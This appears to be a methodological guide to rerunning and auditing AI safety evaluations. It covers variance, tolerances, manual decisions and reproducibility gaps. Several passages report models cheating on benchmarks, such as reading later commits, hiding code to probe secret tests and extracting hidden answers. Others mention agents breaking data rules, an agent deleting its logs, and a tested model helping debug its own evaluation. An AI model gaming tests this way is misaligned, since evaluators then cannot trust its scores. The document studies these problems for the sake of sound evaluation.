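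The comparison requires the old grader, so the evaluator should start it well before the grader's shutdown date. Until then, she can include about 50 old transcripts in every grading run and compare the new verdicts with the stored ones, which would reveal a large change on the provider's servers. A grader with downloadable weights would avoid both problems, because she could keep using it as long as she has the hardware to run it. Judging by the evidence from Gautam and colleagues, she would need a fairly large one, and it might still miss about a tenth of the serious cases that GPT-5 flags.

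## Judging whether a rerun agrees with the original

To judge a rerun of the 200-task test, a colleague has to know how large a gap chance alone can produce.

### Variation between tasks and between attempts

A score depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to write and what the agent did in each attempt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the source of much of the practice described here, expresses the variance of a score as the sum of the variance from these two sources. A rerun uses the same tasks, so any chance difference from the original score comes from variation between attempts.

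Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt at task i ends in harm. The variance of one attempt is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for a task that always ends the same way and largest, 0.25, for a task that could go either way. If a run makes K independent attempts at each of n tasks, then

Variance of the run's mean = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n²K)

Variance of the difference between two such runs = 2 Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n²K)

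In 95% of cases, the difference should be no larger than 1.96 times the square root of the second variance.

Suppose the evaluator runs her test on another model, which behaves like this:

| Tasks | Chance of harm in one attempt | p(1 − p) per task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 |

The expected rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. For two runs with one attempt per task, the variance of the difference in rates is 2 × 10 / 200² = 0.0005. The standard deviation is therefore 2.24 percentage points, so the two rates should differ by at most about 4.4 points in 95% of cases.

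The usual binomial formula, which uses only the overall rate, gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200 = 0.0021 and a band of about 9.0 points. This band is too wide because 0.16 of the 0.21 in that formula (0.3 × 0.7) comes from differences between tasks and only 0.05 from differences between attempts. If the colleague finds 37%, the result falls within the binomial band. But with an unchanged set-up, a gap of 7 points would occur in fewer than 1 in 300 reruns, so something has almost certainly changed.

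Making five attempts per task in both runs narrows the band from 4.4 to about 2.0 points. If the first evaluator made only one attempt per task, five attempts per task by the colleague narrow it only to 3.4 points, and no number of attempts on his side would bring it below 3.1.

The binomial formula is still right for a team that writes 200 new tasks of the same kind, because the choice of tasks then affects the score too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against reporting only the variation between attempts when the claim is about a general ability.

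### Measured variation

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The table compares some of its results with the binomial formula.

| Model and scaffold | Mean score | Standard deviation by the binomial formula | Measured standard deviation |
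|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but all four estimates are well below the binomial value, as expected when many tasks nearly always end the same way.

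Scores on small tests vary far more. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each on mathematics tests, including one with 30 problems and one with 40. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure looks too high, because independent attempts at 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. It may be the range of scores across seeds instead. In their main results, which use ten seeds per model, the standard deviation reaches 8.9 points on the 30-problem test AIME'24.

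Differences between random seeds can make a model appear to have improved when it has not. The Open-RS models were reported to score 10 to 15 points higher than the model they started from. Over ten seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the starting model on AIME'24 and between 28.9% and 31.3% for the three Open-RS versions, with no significant improvement. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size.

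### Estimating each task's probability

The evaluator never knows pᵢ exactly, but if she makes K attempts at a task and c of them end in harm, she can estimate it as c/K. Putting this estimate into p(1 − p) gives a value that is too small on average, so she multiplies it by K/(K − 1). A task with two harmful outcomes in five attempts contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.30. With a single attempt per task, the estimate is always 0 or 1, and the run gives no information about how much outcomes vary between attempts at the same task.

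Five attempts give little information about any one task. A task that ends in harm half the time will give the same result in all five attempts about one time in 16. The errors for individual tasks largely cancel in the sum over 200 tasks, and the formula uses only that sum.

If both evaluators made only one attempt per task, they can estimate the standard deviation of the difference as √F / n, where F is the number of tasks whose verdict changed between the runs. In the example, about 20 verdicts should change, which gives √20 / 200, or 2.24 points again. Suppose 24 verdicts change, 19 from safe to harmful and 5 the other way. The net change is 14 tasks, or 14 / √24 = 2.9 standard deviations, which is well outside the 95% band of 1.96.

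The spread of overall scores across a few runs of the whole test is an imprecise estimate of the true spread. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Wang simulated a test with 100 questions and five runs and found that the variance estimate from overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual questions.

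The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a fault on the provider's servers can affect many tasks in the same run. If the overall scores from ten runs spread much more widely than the formula predicts, something the evaluator hasn't held constant is changing from run to run.

### Tasks that belong together

Test builders often write tasks in families, such as 50 scenarios in four wordings each. Those 200 tasks provide less information about how a system would perform on new scenarios than 200 unrelated tasks would. When Miller accounted for this grouping in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

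The band widens if the tasks in a family share something that varies by chance, such as a search result that the harness fetches once and reuses. Similar wording alone doesn't widen it, because a rerun uses the same families. Suppose the 40 uncertain tasks in the example form ten families of four, and the four tasks in each family always have the same outcome within a run. The band then doubles from 4.4 to 8.8 points. To account for this, the evaluator adds up the harmful outcomes in each family for each attempt and computes the variance from those totals.

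### Agreement on individual tasks

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, warns that two runs can have the same rate and still differ on which tasks are harmful. The differences between runs can be large. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each and solved 47 at least once, but only 14 every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the environment started from the same state each time. A rerun therefore can't be relied on to reproduce the result of a single attempt at a single task.

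The number of changed verdicts, however, is predictable. For two single-attempt runs, it should be about Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 20 in the example, and between 14 and 26 in roughly 95% of cases. If the colleague also finds 30% but 60 verdicts have changed, the two rates agree by accident. A new grader could cause that many changes.

When a verdict changes, it may be hard to see why from a list of tool calls. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents on tasks with email and calendar tools and found that repeated runs tended to use the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. In the invoice task, the account number is one such argument, and it determines whether the invoice is forged.

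*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks. In the example it is 0.16 / 0.21, or 0.76. A high value means attempts at the same task mostly agree. But an evaluator could raise it just by adding tasks that always end the same way, so it shouldn't replace the count of changed verdicts.

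### Rare behaviours

Some of the most worrying behaviours found in safety tests are rare. If an agent deletes its own logs in 1% of runs, a repeat of 100 runs will miss the behaviour with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so not seeing it again is weak evidence against the original result. A rerun would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The original rate is uncertain too. One case in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The lower part of that range deserves more weight than usual, because people report striking behavior only when they happen to see it. Even five cases in the first 100 runs and none in the next 100 would be weak evidence of a change. If the rate stayed the same, five cases would split that unevenly by chance about 6% of the time.

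The variance formula fails when no run shows the behaviour, because the estimated variance is then zero and so is the width of the band. Exact binomial calculations avoid this problem, and show that zero cases in 100 runs are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue more generally that error bars based on the normal distribution are inadequate for small, specialised tests.

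In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 312 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules about which data the program could use. At that rate, someone who repeated the experiment with three runs would have a 91% chance of seeing no violation.

A stored transcript proves that a behaviour happened, even if many reruns fail to reproduce it. Reruns can test how often the behaviour happens and whether a fault in the original set-up caused it. The evaluator should report the rate of the worst outcomes separately from the average, as Gautam and colleagues do, because a good average can hide them.

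### Setting the tolerance before the rerun

Both evaluators should write down what counts as agreement before the colleague sees his score. Afterwards, it is too easy to choose the 9-point band if they like the result and the 4.4-point band if it looks wrong. The band must come from the test itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured isn't a constant that applies to other tasks and models.

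The rule needs two numbers: the band that chance can explain and the largest difference that wouldn't change any decision, say 5 points. The colleague has shown agreement only if the whole 95% interval around the observed difference lies within 5 points of zero. If he finds a difference of 1.5 points with one attempt per task, the interval is −2.9 to 5.9, so the result is inconclusive. With the same difference and five attempts per task, the interval is −0.5 to 3.5, so the runs agree.

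A small difference from a small rerun is therefore weak evidence of agreement or disagreement. By Miller's sample-size formula, the smallest real shift that two runs in the example have an 80% chance of detecting is 6.3 points with one attempt per task and 2.8 points with five. For agents with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

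Published claims of stability need checking before anyone bases a tolerance on them. Gautam and colleagues report that a safety score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9. But the nine runs were apparently part of the same ten, which would explain the small difference. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 / 9 is about 0.9. The averages of two separate sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points.

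One in 20 faithful reruns will fall outside a 95% band. If the evaluators compare ten independent categories of harm, each with its own 95% band, a faithful rerun will fall outside at least one of them about 40% of the time. They should name one main score in advance or widen the bands.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If the rerun falls outside the tolerance, the two evaluators can look for the cause by exchanging one component at a time. The cheapest checks come first:

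1. They compare the recorded commits, resolved configurations, data hashes and image digests, and list every difference.
2. They compute both scores from the stored transcripts with one analysis program, then have one grader mark both sets. If the gap disappears, the cause is in the scoring and not in the agent's behaviour.
3. They run both complete set-ups again, in the same week. If the original set-up now gives the new score, something outside both packages has changed, probably the hosted model or a live service.
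4. They put one component of the original into the colleague's set-up, run it with several attempts per task, and take it out again before they try the next.
5. When a component closes the gap, they put the colleague's version of it into the original set-up. The gap should reappear.

Grading, the second step, can account for a difference of several points between a rerun and the original. In *PLE* (2026), an engineering test for agents, other models regraded stored runs. On 44 of its tasks, changing the grader to Gemini 4 Argon raised that model's own score by 3.6 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.3. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a grader marked the same transcripts three times. Grader noise alone produced standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 points in two models' scores, close to the variation between complete runs.

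For the colleague who found 37% instead of 30%, the later steps might look like this, with five attempts per task:

| Set-up | Harmful rate |
|---|---|
| original, run again | 30.3% |
| colleague's, run again | 36.8% |
| colleague's, with the original container image | 37.3% |
| colleague's, with the original tasks and fixtures | 36.4% |
| colleague's, with the original harness | 30.7% |
| original, with the colleague's harness | 36.5% |

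The rerun differs from the original because the two harnesses count steps differently. The old harness counts every message as a step, while the new one counts only replies, which gives the agent more time to complete the harmful request. Comparing the configurations did not reveal this because both set a limit of 30 steps.

Each row takes 1,000 attempts. With too few attempts, exchanging one part of the setup may not show whether that part affects the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues exchanged the harness for two models and kept everything else fixed, with three seeds each. On AIME'24, one model scored 26.6% with both harnesses, while the second scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Given the variation they measured elsewhere for the second model, three seeds are too few to distinguish its 4.5-point gap from chance.

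The evaluators can save money by testing only the tasks whose verdicts changed, but they then have to rerun both complete set-ups on those tasks. This is because some of the verdicts changed by chance, and the gap on those tasks will shrink whichever component is exchanged.

Exchanging one component at a time can also fail when two of them interact, for example if a new prompt causes harm only with a new scaffold. Evaluators then need to run the combinations. Gautam and colleagues did this on a larger scale, varying the tested model, the grader and the auditor (a third model that plays the user). The tested model explained the largest share of the variation in scores, but the other two also had substantial effects. Changing the auditor affected the differences between the tested models more than changing the grader did.

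## Manual steps in evaluation and how to replace or record them

Exchanging one component at a time can trace a disagreement to the code, the data or a grader, but not to an unrecorded manual decision by the first evaluator, because neither package contains it. In the 200-task test, she chose one of three versions of the instructions, restarted four tasks and settled task 117 herself. Larger evaluations involve many more decisions like these, from the first draft of a prompt to the choice of headline figure.

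### Tuning prompts and tools

Before a run, people adjust prompts, tools and limits until the model performs as well as they think it can. These adjustments nearly always raise the score in a capability test, because people keep the changes that work. Anthropic studied where Claude Opus 4.6 failed in tests of dangerous biological capabilities and wrote new prompts to address those failures.

The gain can be small or very large. Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.84% to 81.4% when Anthropic added a paragraph telling it, among other things, to ideally use its tools more than 100 times. On a task that asks the model to speed up low-level code, its best speed-up was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

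Tuning can also favour one model over another. OpenAI (2025) reports that a context limit of 256,000 tokens improved o4-mini's result on SWE-bench Verified by about 3%, but o3's by less than 1%.

In the 200-task test, the rate went up if the evaluator kept the instructions that produced the most harm and down if she kept those that produced the least. Picking the highest of three scores also adds an upward bias, as choosing the best snapshot does, even if the versions are equally good. For the model in the previous section, this bias averages about 1.3 points. She can avoid it by comparing the versions on separate practice tasks and committing her choice before she runs the 200 tasks.

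### Repairing broken tasks

Repairs tend to raise capability scores, because people usually notice a broken task when a good answer fails. Anthropic made three repairs to GraphWalks, a test in which the model follows links through a network described in a very long text. The original scoring code gave no credit when the model correctly returned an empty list, and the new code gives full credit. Anthropic also removed 24 wrong entries from the reference answers, none of them from problems whose scores it reported. Finally, it reworded an instruction that some models had read as "up to N steps away" and others as "exactly N steps away".

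All three repairs seem right. Anthropic printed the old and new versions of the scoring code and the wording, so other developers can make the same changes before comparing scores.

Evaluators are less likely to notice faulty tasks when the faults make the model look safer. An evaluator who rereads only the tasks marked harmful may find that task 42 counted an ordinary refund as harm, but she will miss a task that ended safely only because the invoice it mentions isn't in the mailbox. She should also check a random sample of the tasks marked safe.

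The model being tested may now help fix its own evaluation. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the code that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence its own test this way, though it found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. Evaluators can reduce the risk by labelling every commit that a model wrote and having a person, or at least a different model, review it before the run.

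### Restarting attempts and dropping tasks

Restarting a crashed attempt causes no bias if the crash was unrelated to the agent's behaviour. But suppose the agent tries to send a forged invoice in half of all attempts at a task, and sending it makes the mock mail server hang in a fifth of those. If the evaluator restarts the task until an attempt finishes, she will record harm 44% of the time (0.4 / 0.9) instead of 50%. If she counts crashed attempts as safe, she will record it 40% of the time.

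Restarting tasks because of their results biases the evaluation more. If an evaluator repeats only the tasks that ended in harm, to double-check them, and keeps the second result, a task with a 50% chance of harm will count as harmful only 25% of the time. For the model in the previous section, this would lower the expected rate from 30% to 25%. A script can avoid this bias by restarting tasks only after listed types of error, up to a fixed number of times, without access to the verdict.

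Some evaluators drop failed attempts instead of restarting them. In its tests of o1 on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave the model five tries per problem and averaged only the tries that produced a code change. A problem counted as unsolved if none of the five did. If two tries produce no code change and two of the other three are correct, the model gets 67% for that problem instead of 40%. This rule can raise a score but never lower it. Because OpenAI stated the rule, anyone with the transcripts could compute the score with and without it.

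Dropping tasks can raise or lower a score. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI used a fixed set of 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because the other 23 wouldn't run on its infrastructure. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them. Readers can calculate this range for any score, but they can't narrow it without knowing which problems were dropped.

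Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the institute's own runs, describes a similar exclusion in more detail. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but expects a much smaller change because other runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving out the 16 problems would change a published score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

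Leaving out a few tasks matters more when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic checks whether its models solve more than half of 45 especially long SWE-bench problems. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, or 47.2%. If someone had dropped three problems that the model never solved, its score would have been 50.6%, above the threshold. Anthropic skipped three of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench for reasons of infrastructure and time, but this hardly matters. The model's average success rate on the other 37 was 93%, and it would still have scored 86% overall if it had failed all three.

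### Grading by hand

A person who grades doubtful cases may favour the result she expects. In the 200-task test, the checking program marks 29 tasks as harmful and the grading model marks 47. If the 47 include all 29, the evaluator decides the 18 disputed tasks, and her verdicts can change the share of tasks counted as harmful by up to 9 percentage points.

A written rule can settle many of these cases. For example, the rule "A forged message that leaves the mailbox counts as harm, even if no money moves" settles task 117 and every task like it. For the remaining cases, two people can grade each transcript without seeing the model's name or each other's verdict.

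Rechecking only some answers also creates a bias. Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought this was unlikely even with three months of better tools, three thought it was likely with them, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these last five had given other answers inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, which made the headline result 0 of 16.

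The five corrections may well be right, but Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the other 11, so this step could only lower the count. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by asking all 16 the same follow-up question.

### Reading transcripts for cheating

Models sometimes succeed by exploiting a fault in the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each repository's full history, including later commits, and the model read the solutions there. A developer pointed this out on X, but only after the result had attracted considerable attention.

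Reading transcripts before publication can reveal cheating, but evaluators still have to decide how to score it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, both Anthropic and OpenAI used a monitor model to look for attempts in which the agent had found the answer online. Anthropic's staff read the flagged transcripts and marked only confirmed cases as wrong, while OpenAI marked every flagged attempt as wrong. OpenAI's rule is easier to reproduce because it needs no human judgement, but the tested model loses credit for any correct answer the monitor flags by mistake.

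Anthropic's improved detection program also found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The two BrowseComp corrections described earlier followed different rules. Anthropic marked the three single-agent answers wrong without rerunning the problems, but it reran the 11 multi-agent problems, and eight of those answers stayed correct.

Both scores therefore fell by three answers out of 1,266. If Anthropic had also rerun the three single-agent problems and a similar share had stayed correct, that score would have been about 83.9% instead of 83.73%. The difference is tiny, but the rules aren't equivalent, and the difference would be larger on a test with more cheating. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent configuration. The others may still include answers that the new program would flag. If so, the published gap between the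 best configuration and the rest is slightly too small.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule mattered far more. METR (2026) found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules:

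| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The results differ so much because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a handful of attempts can determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. This explains the wide interval, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

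Each rule also rests on a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

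A rule chosen in advance would have made the headline figure less arbitrary but no more accurate. In a case like this, the range is the most informative result. METR also believes that scaffold prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so anyone repeating the test needs those texts as well as the rule.

### Choosing which result to report

An evaluation run usually produces more scores than developers publish prominently, so someone has to choose which to feature. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use tools, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its highest effort setting and 62.7% at the next one down. Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.6%, so the choice of setting determines whether Opus 4.6 ranks above or below both. Anthropic put the lower score in its main table, which uses the highest setting by default, and the higher score in a footnote. On BrowseComp, it turned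 off the model's extended reasoning because the score was better without it. Anthropic disclosed both choices, but readers could have predicted only the first, which followed the table's default.

People can also change the threshold used to interpret a score. In one Anthropic trial, biology experts with access to the model wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. It then lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it considered that figure more representative of the obstacles in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the conclusion. An average of 3 would have counted as a sign of growing capability under the old threshold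 but not under the new one.

Sometimes another organisation has a say in what an evaluator publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. An evaluator should disclose any such right, because it can affect which results readers see.

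### Scripts, rules and logs

If a step needs no judgement, a script should carry it out. If it needs judgement but the evaluator can foresee the kind of case, she can write a rule before she sees any results. For everything else, she can record the decision. Most steps need some of each:

| Step | What a script can do | What to decide before the results | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuning | run every version on practice tasks | how to choose a version and when to stop | all versions and their scores |
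| repairing tasks | check that a known good solution passes | which faults justify a repair | old and new text, reason |
| restarting attempts | restart after listed errors | maximum number of restarts | every failed attempt |
| dropping tasks | apply an exclusion file | valid reasons for exclusion | task, reason, effect on the score |
| grading by hand | hide the model's name and assign transcripts | what counts as harm in borderline cases | each person's verdict |
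| looking for cheating | flag suspicious transcripts | whether a confirmed case means failure, rerun or exclusion | every flagged case and the decision |
| reporting | compute all planned scores | main score and threshold | every departure from the plan |

If a rule written in advance turns out to be a bad one, the evaluator should still report the score it gives, along with the score under the better rule and her reason for preferring that rule. If she silently replaced the rule, nobody could tell whether she had improved the test or picked the rule that gave the result she wanted.

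A versioned file should record each manual decision with its reason, author and time. The scoring code should read that file, because a separate note can differ from what the code did. Git stores an author and a time with every commit, but the person making the commit can set both. If it matters that a rule was written before the run, the evaluator can send the rule's content hash to someone else beforehand.

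### An exclusion file for the 200-task test

Suppose the evaluator reviews her tasks after the first run and finds five faulty ones. One is task 42, the ordinary refund that she had counted as harmful. In tasks 61, 88, 139 and 171, the invoice that the user mentions is missing from the mailbox. The agent looked for it, reported that it couldn't find it and stopped, so these four counted as safe. She writes this file:

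```yaml
task_version: 3-A
exclusions:
  - tasks: [42]
    reason: ordinary refund, so the request is not harmful
    rule: E1, request does not match the definition of harm
    decided_by: A. Moreno
    time: 2026-02-12T10:40Z
    verdicts_known: true
  - tasks: [61, 88, 139, 171]
    reason: invoice missing from the mailbox
    rule: E2, fixture makes the harmful action impossible
    decided_by: A. Moreno
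    time: 2026-02-12T11:15Z
    verdicts_known: true
```

The scoring program loads the file and stops if an entry lacks a reason, an author or a time. It then computes the rate with and without the exclusions:

| Tasks included | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 | 46 | 23.0% |
| without task 42 | 45 of 199 | 22.6% |
| without the four tasks with a missing invoice | 46 of 196 | 23.5% |
| without all five | 45 of 195 | 23.1% |

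The final rate is almost the same as the original only because the two exclusions shift it in opposite directions. If she had reviewed only harmful outcomes, she would have reported 22.6%.

The four tasks with missing invoices also make the score uncertain. With task 42 excluded, the rate on the remaining 199 tasks would be 22.6% if the agent had behaved safely in all four and 24.6% if it had caused harm in all four. She can resolve this by repairing the mailbox and rerunning those tasks under a new task version. Until then, the program can print the range next to the score.

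The line "verdicts_known: true" records that the evaluator had seen the results when she decided which tasks to exclude. An exclusion file can't stop her from dropping inconvenient tasks. If she removed ten harmful ones for weak reasons, the rate would fall to 18.9%. But a colleague could read the reasons, delete the entries he disagrees with and recompute the score in seconds, without running the model.

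### Expert work that nobody can script

Some evaluations depend on skilled people reacting to what the model does. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and change their approach after every response. A script would only repeat old attacks. Much elicitation can't be scripted either, because nobody can write down in advance how to find a scaffold that more than doubles a result. Requiring every step to be reproducible would therefore make these tests more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

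Evaluators can still record enough for others to judge the effort and organise a comparable one:

- the budget in working hours, model use and calendar time
- the number of people, their fields and their experience with such models
- the instructions they received and the tools they could use
- every attempt, including the failures

Anthropic's account of its biological red-teaming of Opus 4.6 covers part of this list. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, assessed how useful the model was from the first idea to the spread of a biological agent. They found it helpful for speed and breadth but not consistently capable of new insights. Anthropic doesn't state how many hours they spent, so readers can't tell whether more time might have changed that finding.

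The virus-protocol trial shows how much the budget can matter. Anthropic gave the groups different amounts of time for different models:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The groups with more time made fewer critical errors, so the time limits could explain the whole ranking. Anthropic warns that the conditions may account for some of the differences. A reader who didn't know the time limits would probably conclude that Opus 4.6 is less helpful for this task than its predecessor.

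The conclusion also has to match what the experts did. Suppose two fraud specialists spend 40 hours trying to make the agent in the 200-task test empty a customer's account, and all 130 attempts fail. The evaluator can report that result, but she can't use the formula for rare behaviours to claim a success rate below about 2.3%. The attempts weren't independent samples of what real attackers would try, and a team with different skills might succeed on the first day.

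A successful attack is easier to pass on, because the evaluator can save its prompts and fixtures as a new task, which a colleague can run many times to measure how often the attack works. Comparing models on this task requires care. If the next model resists the saved attack, its developer may have fixed only that attack, and the experts would have to start over.

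## Where documented and actual procedures have differed

A colleague can only repeat what the evaluator wrote down, and that may not match what she ran. Such gaps have four common causes, which the 200-task test can illustrate:

- Omission: the description leaves out a detail that affects the result. The evaluator doesn't mention that she restarted four tasks.
- Error: the description was wrong from the start. She writes that the agent could give 30 replies, but her harness stopped it after 30 messages.
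- Ageing: the description was right when she wrote it, but something has changed since. Her installation guide worked in February and fails in August because a library has dropped a command.
- Misunderstanding: two organisations have different set-ups in mind. She tells the agent that it can't reach the internet, while the contractor who runs the sandbox has left the connection open.

A careful reader can often spot an omission and ask about it. Errors and misunderstandings are harder to notice because the description looks complete.

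### Details that papers leave out

The March 2026 study *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, the source of the 39% figure quoted earlier, tested whether outsiders can run published safety benchmarks. It covered all 31 benchmark papers its researchers found on prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and hallucination (made-up facts) from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 27 had public repositories. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently followed each repository's instructions and gave up if the code still didn't run after four hours. The work took more than 220 person-hours. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

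| Result | Papers | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| example scripts ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| example scripts ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
| code didn't run | 3 | 10% |
| no code to run | 7 | 23% |

The 39% is a share of papers, although the abstract gives it as a share of repositories. The code ran unchanged for half of the 24 papers that offered it. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine. Only five papers came with a flawless installation guide.

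The test was lenient, because the study counted the better result when the two researchers got different ones, and nobody checked whether the scripts reproduced the published scores. However, practice may have improved since the sample ended in November 2024. The researchers found no significant improvement in whether the code ran over the two years sampled, but with so few papers they could have missed a moderate one.

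In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked at articles with language model experiments from two 2024 conferences and tried to reproduce results. Most of these articles are not about safety, but they depend on hosted models, as many safety evaluations do.

| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| examined | 85 |
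| used OpenAI models | 69 |
| of those, code and data seemed complete at first | 18 |
| code was complete enough to run | 5 |
| results reproduced fully | 0 |
| results reproduced partly | 2 |
| results not reproduced | 3 |

Most of the losses were due to missing material. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight didn't name the model or gave only a general name such as "ChatGPT". Only 29 reported the temperature, and 50 reported the prompts.

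Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five remaining experiments up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study, and checked whether the published values fell within the 95% range of their results. The largest gap was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. It had reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python, but 15 reruns gave a range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The original article had named the model only as GPT-4, so the team had to choose a version. The gap of about 25 points could come from a different version, another missing detail or a mistake in the original study, and nobody can tell which without knowing the version originally used.

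A study's conclusions can change too. One of the five articles proposed a way to improve prompts for summarising code. In the reruns, the method still did slightly better than the simpler baseline for Java, but it did worse for Python and PHP. Again, the article hadn't stated the exact model version.

However, "none fully reproduced" makes the result sound worse than it is, because a full reproduction required every published value to fall within its range. In a study of programs that interpret computer logs, 25 of 32 values did, and the others were close. With 32 independent values, even a perfectly faithful rerun would get them all within range only 19% of the time. Angermeir and colleagues also chose not to contact the original researchers, to keep their work independent, though a few emails might have settled some of the missing details.

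In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger sample of 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They checked the papers and repositories by hand for signs of poor reproducibility, such as missing scripts or unspecified software versions, without rerunning the experiments. They found modest improvements in recent years but persistent gaps in code, version information and documentation.

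### What company reports leave out

AI companies can also leave out the reasoning that connects a score to a safety claim. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI placed it below the company's threshold for high risk without explaining why or stating what result would have met the threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. For one group of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model.

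An outsider could rerun these tests, get exactly the same scores and still be unable to check the conclusion.

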